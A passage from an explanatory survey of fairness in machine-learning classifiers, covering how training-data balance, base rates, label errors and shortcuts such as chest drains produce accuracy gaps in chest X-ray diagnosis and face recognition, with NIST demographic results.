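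Different base rates can also create a gap by leaving one group with too few positive examples. Ma and colleagues compare a classifier trained on the original data with one trained after adding real positives from group B until both groups have the same base rate. If the base rates are 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the odds of being positive are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of four. At inputs where every positive belongs to group B, adding the positives multiplies the classifier's odds by four, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.63. At inputs where half of the positives belong to group B, the odds rise by a factor of 2.5, and 0.3 becomes 0.52. Where no positives belong to group B, the score doesn't change. People in group B who were just below the threshold are therefore the most likely to gain.

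This theorem is about true positive rates, and a low score may still be the best prediction. If the base rates really differ, a classifier trained on the balanced data gives people in group B higher scores than their actual chances justify and makes more false alarms. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier trained on the original data may still be more accurate on the real population.

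They also ran simulations in which they trained a logistic regression on artificial data, with 15 inputs whose distribution differed by group and label. In one, they kept the training set at 6,000 records and half of each group positive, but reduced group B from 3,000 records to 60. The equal opportunity gap generally widened as group B shrank, while overall performance stayed fairly stable and so again did little to reveal the gap. In another, they kept both groups at 3,000 records and reduced the number of positives in group B from 1,500 to 30. The gap widened at first, then narrowed when group B had very few positives, because the classifier had begun to miss positives in both groups. The gap followed the same pattern on Compas, where the cause was wrong labels instead of a shortage of positives.

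Ma and colleagues chose distributions that allow an effect, so their simulations show that underrepresentation can matter, but not how often it does. On benchmark data, Zhioua and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect of underrepresentation was significant mainly at extreme splits. They drew samples of a fixed size, for example 1,000 records, trained 30 models for each split, and concentrated on cases where one group supplied as little as one record in a thousand. Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Adult dataset, where the gap for women hardly changed when they deleted 80% of the women's records but more than doubled when they deleted all of them.

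For a group that really is too small, Ma and colleagues tested giving each of its records more weight in training and generating artificial records, for instance by interpolating between existing ones. Artificial records generally narrowed the gap more than extra weight did, but the results became unstable when group B had only a few dozen records, because there was too little to interpolate from. Even with perfect balance, a gap remains if the two groups' positives have different inputs, since a single rule will then catch a larger share of one group's positives than of the other's.

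## Chest X-ray diagnosis: sex balance and accuracy

Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays that record each patient's sex, so researchers can test whether a classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women diagnoses both equally well. Most studies use three collections: 112,120 images from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 224,316 from Stanford Hospital (CheXpert), and 377,110 from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR). Men account for 52% to 60% of the images in each. In all three, software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' written reports.

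Ceccon and colleagues removed all women's X-rays from the NIH training data, which produced only a small gap in true positive rates. An earlier team had varied the share of women in smaller steps.

### Training on different mixes of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues built training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. They kept the total number of images constant and included the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so neither the amount of data nor the base rates could explain a difference. They trained a neural network to score each image for 14 diseases, repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, and measured the AUC separately for men and women.

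Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, the AUC for that sex, averaged over all diseases, was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and on the CheXpert dataset.

Raising one sex's share of the training set above half did not further improve results for that sex. A network trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well on women as one trained on women alone, although it had learned from half as many women. The same was true for men, so the balanced training set was the best choice for both sexes. Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that diversity gives a network more information, and they urged regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to ask for sex balance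 explicitly.

They attributed the losses to anatomy, because men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray and a network adapts to the bodies in its training data. One of their own results suggests that this is not the whole explanation. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, the network did better on men than on women in the NIH data even when it had trained only on women. If anatomy were the whole explanation, the network should always do better on the sex with more training images, and about equally well on both when the numbers are equal.

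### Gaps that remain whatever the mix

Some researchers suspected that breast tissue contributed to the accuracy gap between the sexes, because it absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, after changing how they sampled the data. A single patient can have up to 184 images in the NIH collection and 89 in CheXpert, so a few very ill people can dominate training. The labelling software also made mistakes. For example, it could read "no change from previous" in a report as a sign that the patient had no disease. The team therefore used one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease whenever there was one.

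This choice raised the AUC considerably over picking each patient's image at random, especially in the NIH data. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that many images labelled as disease-free actually show disease. For each disease, they then trained separate networks on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women, with ten random splits. Unlike the 2020 team, they kept the difference in base rates between men and women found in the data.

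The sex ratio in the training data affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases. For most of the six diseases labelled in both collections, the men's and women's results did not cross over as the ratio changed, though they would have if accuracy were always higher for the majority sex. In several cases, accuracy was higher for the same sex throughout. For pneumothorax, it was higher for men at every ratio in the NIH data and higher for women in CheXpert.

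Anatomical differences between the sexes can't easily explain that reversal, because they are the same in Maryland and California. The team also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, but accuracy fell only slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network had trained on. Something about the NIH images was producing the gap, but Weng and colleagues could not identify it.

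### The chest drain

A year later, three of the same researchers and a new colleague found a likely explanation for the gap between the sexes. In *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), they grouped test images by how similarly the network represented them, then compared the groups on which it performed best and worst. These groups differed in how many images showed a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air that has collapsed a lung. Earlier work had shown that pneumothorax classifiers rely on drains, but nobody had used this to explain a gap between the sexes.

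A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, so in the training data drains appear much more often on images with that label. Because a drain predicts the label, the network learns to raise its score whenever one is visible. This helps with pneumothorax patients who already have a drain, but it leads to mistakes on those who do not have one yet, and on people who have a drain but no pneumothorax, for instance because the lung has re-expanded. If either of the last two groups is more common in one sex, the AUC will be lower for that sex, even if the network makes no use of sex.

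Volunteers and radiologists had already marked drains on some of the images for other studies. The shares of patients with a drain were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |

The size of the effect can be estimated by imagining a classifier that looks for drains and nothing else. Its AUC within each sex would be:

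AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of ill patients with a drain − share of other patients with a drain)

In CheXpert, going by the drain alone gives an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. Drains are equally common in ill men and ill women, but they are more common in healthy men than in healthy women, so they cause more false alarms among men. Real networks also learn signs of the disease itself. Suppose a network ranks an ill patient above a healthy one 80% of the time when both have a drain or neither does, and otherwise ranks the patient with the drain higher. Its AUC would be 0.79 for men and 0.83 for women, the same gap of 0.04.

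In the NIH data, nobody had marked drains on images without pneumothorax, so only half of the calculation is possible. The difference among patients with pneumothorax would by itself put men ahead by about 0.03. The shortcut therefore favours women in CheXpert and men in the NIH data, which matches the reversal that Weng and colleagues saw. The shortcut also explains why their other changes had so little effect. Adding women to the training data does not change who has a drain, and cropping leaves any part of a drain that lies in the upper chest. Training on a different hospital's images does not help, because drains are associated with pneumothorax there too.

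Olesen and colleagues checked the explanation in two ways. In both collections, the network gave higher scores to images with drains, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. They then compared the AUC for men and women on two sets of CheXpert test images. The gap was significant when drains appeared at their natural frequency (p < 0.001), but not when they were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1).

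The team concludes that drains explain most of the gap but not all of it, and a gap that is not significant may still exist. Men and women in the data also differed in their other illnesses, which the team did not investigate further. The drain labels are imperfect. Some came from people without medical training, the volunteers' project dropped images on which the volunteers disagreed, and two earlier studies reported very different shares of NIH pneumothorax patients with drains.

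Equalizing drains in the test images shows where the accuracy gap between men and women came from, but the network still uses drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed have no drain, so the network does worst on the men and women who most need a diagnosis.

The same method found another possible source of error in detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of those sampled from the network's worst group had heart monitor wires on the image, against 10% from its best group. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% for the worst group and 99% for the best. The wires therefore seem to raise the network's atelectasis score, but the team did not test whether they explain a gap between men and women.

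Medical care can affect a measured accuracy gap through treatments visible on the image, and also through delayed access to care, as Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. People with poor access to care tend to reach a hospital later, when their disease is more advanced and easier to detect. A classifier may then appear to do as well on them as on everyone else, or better, because the hospital never saw their early cases, which are harder to detect.

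### When the mix matters

An earlier study of brain scans reached a different conclusion about the training mix. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. One was a neural network that used the whole three-dimensional scan, and the other was a logistic regression with four inputs: age, the total volume of the brain and its surrounding fluid, and the volumes of two brain regions that shrink in Alzheimer's disease. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, keeping its size at 379 people and the share with Alzheimer's at 34%.

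The sex mix of the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression, which was also more accurate than the neural network. The neural network tended to do better on both sexes when more of the training scans came from women, but this trend was significant only on the harder task of predicting which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's within five years. On that task, having more women in the training data improved accuracy for both sexes and AUC for men.

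Petersen and colleagues suggest that the disease may have differed in severity between the men and women in the study, which would have made women's scans more useful for training, but they did not test this. With only 379 training scans, the network's results may also depend heavily on whose scans were used. The logistic regression's steady results are less surprising, since its inputs were fixed in advance and it had very little to learn. The volume measurements relied on brain maps built from other people's scans, probably of both sexes, so even the training sets without women contained some information about them.

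Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule to predict when the balance of groups in training data affects accuracy. They trained networks on four datasets, then adjusted the last layer of each network on new training sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Leaving some groups out of training lowered accuracy on them. For instance, accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10 points lower when the network had not trained on that source. Leaving out other groups made no difference, as with a network for detecting fluid around the lungs on MIMIC-CXR images, which did equally well on old patients whether or not its last layer had trained on them.

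Latent separation, which is how differently a network represents two groups of people who have the same label, predicted which groups would benefit. Three common explanations did not: that a group was rare in the original training data, that the network did badly on it, or that it had few positive cases. For example, a network trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones represented red and green digits in much the same way, and the mix of colours made no difference to its accuracy. It represented low digits differently from high ones, and its accuracy on either kind fell sharply when that kind was missing from the training data.

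Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on the effect. Let ε be the largest difference between two groups with the same label in how likely they are to fall in any given region of the network's representation. If only the last layer changes, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

A small ε therefore guarantees that the mix has little effect, while a large ε makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee one. The researchers found that sensitivity to the mix rose with separation across their datasets. They also adjusted two large networks that others had trained on more than a million X-rays. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by the angle of the X-ray or by the imaging procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 percentage points.

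The experiments behind this result and the 2020 one differed, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Larrazabal and colleagues trained whole networks to detect 14 diseases, whereas the main 2025 experiments adjusted only the last layer of a network already trained on both sexes. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, the effects of the sex mix were up to ten times as large. A developer who starts from a network already trained on a broad set of patients has less to gain from sex balance than one who starts with a small, one-sided dataset.

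Recent studies also disagree about whether there is a sex gap. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found higher scores for men in all the datasets they examined. On CheXpert the AUC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women, and they link the gap to the larger number of men in the data. But comparing groups within existing datasets cannot separate the effect of having more men from the effects of drains, labels or other differences between men and women.

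Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, also studied CheXpert and found a much smaller sex gap. They measured it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients the model flags. Averaged over four conditions, the gap was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. The base rates of the four conditions were similar in men and women but differed across races. An enlarged heart, for example, appeared on 18.3% of Black patients' images and 11.5% of White patients'. The area under this curve rises with the base rate even when a model ranks patients equally well, so part of the race gap may come from the measure itself.

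On the NIH collection's official test set, *CLARiTy* (2025) reports sex gaps in AUC of only 0.001 to 0.003. These figures are averaged over many diseases, so a higher AUC for men on one disease can cancel out a higher AUC for women on another. Gaps caused by chest drains could likewise cancel out across two hospitals if they favoured men in one and women in the other.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. The team tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia and pneumothorax. No classifier had a significant sex gap in AUC within MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH data or a Vietnamese collection. In a Spanish collection, 8 of 54 classifiers did, and seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart and did better on women.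 When the team pooled patients from all the hospitals, 28 of the 117 classifiers had a significant sex gap, so a gap in pooled data may partly come from differences between hospitals.

These results do not show that earlier teams were wrong about pneumothorax. Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests, which makes small gaps harder to establish. When they averaged the sex gap over hospitals, it typically had to reach about 0.035 to be statistically significant. The gap of 0.04 in the drain calculation would only just be significant by that standard.

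A network's ability to recognize a patient's sex or race does not by itself produce a gap between groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of adapting one large X-ray network to eight diagnoses. The most elaborate method was the most accurate on all eight, and race was easiest to predict from its internal representation, but gaps between groups did not consistently grow or shrink as a result. The largest gaps were in a version that used only the network's early layers, where race was hardest to predict. This is compatible with the findings on latent separation, which concern how much a group's accuracy depends on the training mix, not how large the gap is.

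### The dispute over underdiagnosis

These comparisons rest mainly on the AUC, which depends only on ranking, but a hospital has to choose a threshold and act on the result. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied such decisions in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections, and on all three combined (707,626 images). The label "no finding" meant that the report mentioned none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for that label, which is the share of ill patients whom the classifier labels healthy. They used the same threshold for every group.

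In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women than for men, and also higher for patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher rate. CheXpert and the combined data also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. In the NIH data, the rate was higher for men. The NIH hospital admits patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the "no finding" label in its data rules out a different list of diseases.

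The classifiers labeled healthy patients in the same groups as ill less often. If the classifiers were simply worse at reading these patients' scans, both missed diagnoses and false positives should have risen. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing patients whom the health system already serves badly, and might amplify doctors' mistakes.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment could not support this conclusion. Their first objection is that base rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, 7% of images of White women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 21% of images of Black women under 40. If a scan's appearance is five times as common among healthy people as among ill ones, then by Bayes' rule the probability that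 the patient is healthy is 27% in the first group and 57% in the second. A classifier that can recognize age and race from the scan, as networks often can, will call only the second patient healthy at a threshold of 0.5.

Each of those decisions is the best guess for that patient. But ill people with such scans are missed only in the second group, and healthy people with such scans are wrongly called ill only in the first. From the first group to the second, missed diagnoses rise and false alarms fall, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in the same journal, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that such differences between groups need to be taken into account before attributing a gap to bias. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language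 foundation models in medical imaging*, a study of a newer kind of model trained on images and text together, found the same opposite movement of the two errors. In MIMIC-CXR, it reports underdiagnosis rates that differ by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, two groups that also differ greatly in how often they are ill.

The other objection is that the test labels may be wrong in the same way as the training labels, because the team split each collection at random. Suppose 40 patients in a group are ill but doctors missed 10 of them, so the records show 30. A classifier that finds all 40 will appear to make 10 errors, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes will look perfect. Even without any such bias, the labels are noisy. On CheXpert, the labelling software had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists' own reading, where 1 is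 perfect.

Wrong labels do not easily explain away the 2021 results, however. In the example, the fair classifier's apparent errors are all people it classifies as ill who are recorded as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite error in the groups they worried about, with too many ill people classified as healthy. If doctors had missed illness in those groups, the true underdiagnosis rate would probably be higher than the measured one. Missed diagnoses also raise the share of a group recorded as healthy, and a classifier trained on those records will learn that share as if it were the true base rate. The recorded data cannot show whether young Black women are healthier than older White women or whether doctors missed more of their illnesses.

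Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels might be biased and that base rates differed. They argued that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because an ill person whom a triage system sends to the back of the queue is harmed whatever the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same and do not claim that the classifiers are fair, but they think the cause matters because it determines the remedy. A developer can correct for base rates by changing the thresholds or reweighting the data, while wrong labels have to be replaced.

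Neither side asks for equal selection rates. Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022) argue in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* that this requirement may suit hiring or lending but not diagnosis, because a disease may really be more common in one group.

The 2026 comparison by Lotfinia and colleagues supports the view that many of these gaps arise at the threshold. They gave each classifier one threshold, at which it caught 80% of the positive images in the tuning data. A false positive here is a false alarm, a report of a disease that is absent. Within each hospital, false alarm rates differed significantly between men and women in 93 of 117 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 on CheXpert and none of 54 on the NIH data. The AUC gap by race was not significant for any classifier in either hospital that recorded race. But the false alarm gap by race was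 significant for 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the disease, and for 54 on CheXpert, with a median of 6.

The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall. Lotfinia and colleagues changed the training data and trained 22 further networks, some of them on equal numbers of images from each racial category, but the same pattern of gaps remained. They do not identify the cause of the difference in scores, which could be base rates, biased labels or the way hospitals take the images.

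They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already listed difficulties with separate thresholds. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, the number of thresholds multiplies when groups overlap, and people do not always report the same race from one visit to the next. Equalizing both kinds of error may also require deliberately making the classifier worse for some patients. A hospital can equalize underdiagnosis alone by moving thresholds, but it may then diagnose many more healthy people in one group as ill.

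## Face recognition: accuracy gaps under balanced data

The best-known evidence that a classifier can fail one group far more often than another comes from tests of software that analyses faces. *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and sorted them by sex and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. About 45% of the people were women and 46% had darker skin. In two benchmarks common at the time, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin.

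The table shows the share of each group that the programs labelled with the wrong sex in spring 2017. The paper calls its measure positive predictive value, but the figures are consistent only if they are shares of each group.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
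| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Skin colour alone does not explain the errors. The Chinese program Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, yet it mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women. Photo quality does not fully explain the errors either. On the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and covered a wide range of skin types, Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups.

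Face++ also erred mostly in one direction, labelling about 120 of the 566 women as men but only about 5 of the 704 men as women. It therefore called about 35% of the portraits female, though 45% showed women, which is a behaviour bias as well as a performance bias. A different threshold would have misclassified fewer women and more men, and Buolamwini and Gebru criticized the vendors for giving customers no way to adjust the threshold.

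The audit could not test whether the programs had trained on too few dark-skinned women, because the vendors' documentation did not mention the training data. Many people, especially in the press, infer from results like these that they had. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested only that darker skin might go with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data. Researchers have to train models themselves to find out whether the training mix causes a gap.

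### Labelling a face and matching a face

Most such experiments concern a different task. A program that labels sex assigns every face to one of two categories, whereas face recognition in the strict sense matches a face to an identity. A network learns from photos of thousands of people to turn each photo into a list of numbers, so that photos of the same person get similar lists. It can then compare photos of people who were not in the training data. In verification, it compares two photos and reports a match if their similarity is above a threshold, as when a phone unlocks. In identification, it compares one photo with a gallery of known people, as when police search a database of mugshots.

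Face matching can produce false matches, which link photos of two different people, and missed matches, which fail to link two photos of the same person. "Balanced data" can mean that groups have equal numbers of people or equal numbers of photos per person, in either the training data or the gallery, which is the set of photos searched for a match.

### Varying the mix of men and women

Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, varied all four. They trained six models on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos, by combining three network designs with two training objectives. The standard test set had 14,000 photos of 812 people, half of them women, and none of these people appeared in training. For each test photo, the model picked the most similar of the other test photos and was correct if both showed the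 same person.

In the first experiment, every training set had 70,000 photos of 3,967 people, and the share of women ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. With equal numbers of men and women, all six models still made about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many errors on women as on men. Accuracy on women improved most when the first women were added. One version of MobileFaceNet, a compact network, identified women correctly 88.7% of the time when trained only on men, 92.4% when a tenth of the people were women, and 94.0% when half were.

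The gap closed when about 90% of the people in the training data were women, but mainly because the models got worse at recognizing men. When the share of women rose from 50% to 90%, the accuracy of one version of ResNet-152, a much larger network, fell from 93.6% to 90.2% on men and from 89.7% to 89.4% on women. In all six models, accuracy on women changed by no more than a point. A developer who looked only at the gap would prefer the skewed training set, even though it did not make the models meaningfully more accurate on either women or men.

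The next experiment kept 3,967 men and 3,967 women in the training set but varied the number of photos of each. At the extremes, one sex had about 14 photos per person and the other between three and four. A shortage of photos hurt the larger networks more than a shortage of people did. When men supplied 80% of the photos, the same ResNet-152 was 75.3% accurate on women, compared with 88.6% when men were 80% of the people. Cherepanova and colleagues traced the difference to a common training method that gives every person equal weight, so the network trains repeatedly on the same photos of people who have few. Without that method, a shortage of photos and a shortage of people had similar effects in most of the models they retrained.

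Adding women to the gallery, unlike adding them to the training data, makes women harder to identify, because the models rarely confuse a woman with a man and each new woman is another possible wrong answer for a woman's photo. Adding photos of each woman makes women easier to identify, because one of those photos is more likely to resemble the one being identified. The table gives women's error rate divided by men's for that ResNet-152, so 1 means no gap. When the team varied only the training data or only the gallery, it kept the other balanced.

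| What the team varied | Men 20% | Men 50% | Men 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in training | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Photos per person in training | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| People in the gallery | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Photos per person in the gallery | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| People in both | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Photos per person in both | 0.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The last two rows matter for auditing a model because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test data, which gives both the same skew. If the skew is in the number of people, the effects of skewed training data and skewed test data nearly cancel. The ratio stays at about 1.7 whether men are 20% or 80% of the people, although on a balanced gallery the same change in training raises it from 1.3 to 2.3. If the skew is in the number of photos, the two effects reinforce each other. When men supplied 80% of the photos in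 both training and test data, the model was 92.2% accurate on men and 48.3% on women.

Earlier verification studies that Cherepanova and colleagues survey also found that the demographic mix of the training data affects accuracy, but that an even split does not guarantee equal accuracy. Klare and colleagues (2012) found that training on a single demographic group improved accuracy on that group and lowered it on the others. Albiero and colleagues (2020) balanced both the people and the photos by sex, which reduced the accuracy gap between men and women but did not eliminate it. Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy varied less between racial groups when African people had a larger share of the training photos than when all groups had equal shares.

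### Networks that have not trained at all

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, which an unbalanced training set cannot have biased. On a balanced test set, both designs they tried identified men more accurately than women, averaged over ten random starting points. The networks also identified men more accurately when men supplied 80% of the test photos than they identified women when women supplied 80%. Some of the difference must therefore come from the photos or from how a network's structure processes them. The test does not show which features of the photos are responsible, or how much of a trained network's gap has the same source.

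Like models, people find women's faces harder to match. On a set of difficult identification questions, the scores of models trained on a larger share of men agreed more closely with human volunteers' answers, largely because both did worse on women. Within each sex, though, people and models tended to have trouble with different faces, so they probably fail for different reasons.

### Groups that a model finds harder

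Chen and colleagues split a group's error into variance, noise and model bias. Equal numbers of training examples remove the most common cause of unequal variance but leave the other two. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied one way the model itself can widen a gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If one group's examples are simpler for a given network, the network learns that group first and may perform worse on the other group than if it had trained on the other group alone.

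The amplification factor measures how much training one model on two groups together changes the accuracy gap between them. First, a separate model is trained on each group, with equal numbers of examples. The difference in test accuracy between these models is the estimated difficulty disparity. Then one model is trained on both groups, and the difference in its test accuracy between the groups is the observed disparity. The amplification factor is the observed disparity divided by the estimated one. If separate models reach 90% and 80%, and a joint model reaches 91% and 79%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 12 and the factor is 1.2.

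The factor depends on the network. Bell and Sagun used photos of objects and animals to build 30 artificial tasks, each with an easier and a harder group. ResNet-18, a widely used network, multiplied the gap by 1.19, while LeNet, a much simpler one, multiplied it by 0.84. LeNet may have shrunk the gap only because it did poorly on the tasks overall. Making ResNet-18 wider brought its factor close to 1, and stopping its training early made the factor larger. A developer who never looks at groups can therefore change the gap through ordinary technical choices.

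Bell and Sagun then tested the idea on faces with FairFace, a dataset whose annotators recorded the age, race and sex they perceived in each photo. The task was to sort faces into nine age ranges. They discarded photos until every racial group had the same number and the same mix of ages, so neither underrepresentation nor a difference in base rates could produce a gap. ResNet-18 still did worst on photos of people the annotators saw as Black. The gaps between this group and all but one of the others were larger after joint training than after separate training. The gaps between white people and other groups were smaller after joint training.

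Balancing the data did not close the accuracy gap between Black people and other groups. The gap with every other group shrank when Bell and Sagun put back the photos of Black people that they had discarded, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many photos as each of the others. Doubling the chance that the network saw each of these photos during training also narrowed the gaps, but by less.

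Age is easier to define as a classification task than identity is, so the result may not carry over to matching. The 2022 tables on men and women allow a rough check. A ResNet-50 trained only on men identified 94.0% of men's photos correctly, and one trained only on women identified 87.3% of women's, a gap of 6.7 points. When the training set was half men and half women, the gap was 4.7 points. For MobileFaceNet, the gap fell from 3.0 points to 2.1. Women's photos were harder for these models even when the training set contained only women, but joint training did not widen the gap. The comparison is not exact, because the mixed training sets held half as many people of each sex as the single-sex sets. Still, as with chest X-rays, a gap between the sexes remained under balanced data.

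### The demographic results from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers around the world and publishes their error rates by age, sex and region of birth. It sees the algorithms' outputs but not their training data. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people, can create a gap by itself. False matches differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another. NIST names underrepresentation in the training data as one possible reason.

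False match rates can differ widely between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June 2026 talk by the person who runs these tests at NIST, gives results for one recent algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched pairs of men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

Searching a gallery multiplies such differences, because each search makes many comparisons. In Grother's example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and the algorithm never matches a person from one group to a person from the other. Its false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for the first group and 1 in 10 million for the second. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery produces about 200 false matches in the first group (1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000) and 8 in the second.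 The first group has 25 times as many false matches, although it has a quarter as many people in the gallery.

When a shop checks every customer against a watchlist, almost nobody is on the list, so the base rate is close to zero. By the selection-rate identity, the share of a group that the system flags then nearly equals the group's false positive rate, so staff stop people more often in groups with higher false positive rates. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

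NIST also measures false matches in searches directly. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes examples in which the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. These ratios partly reflect the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 East European and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come only from a woman's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the rate per comparison was roughly 60 times as high for East Asian women and 50 times as high for West African women, so the unequal gallery increased the first gap and reduced the second.

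Other algorithms do much better, and another example in the guide shows rates no more than three times those of East European women. But the problem has persisted as the technology has improved. In 2019 NIST reported higher false match rates for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the oldest and youngest people. Grother said in 2026 that false match rates still depended on demographics for most of the algorithms submitted. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that the leading algorithms had changed in the latest verification results but the disparities remained.

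These tests cannot isolate the effect of training data, but some of their results are consistent with such an effect. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as expected if they were trained on many Chinese people. Face networks also seem to represent men and women very differently, and they rarely mistake a woman for a man. In Alloula and colleagues' 2025 experiments, larger differences in how a model represented groups went with greater sensitivity to the training mix. In the 2022 experiments, leaving either sex out of training clearly lowered accuracy on that sex. A balanced training set avoids that loss, but it did not make the two sexes equally easy to recognize.

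## A health-risk score trained on the cost of care

In the X-ray data, some labels were probably wrong because doctors or software had missed a disease. Accurate labels can also do harm if they measure something other than what the decision is about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

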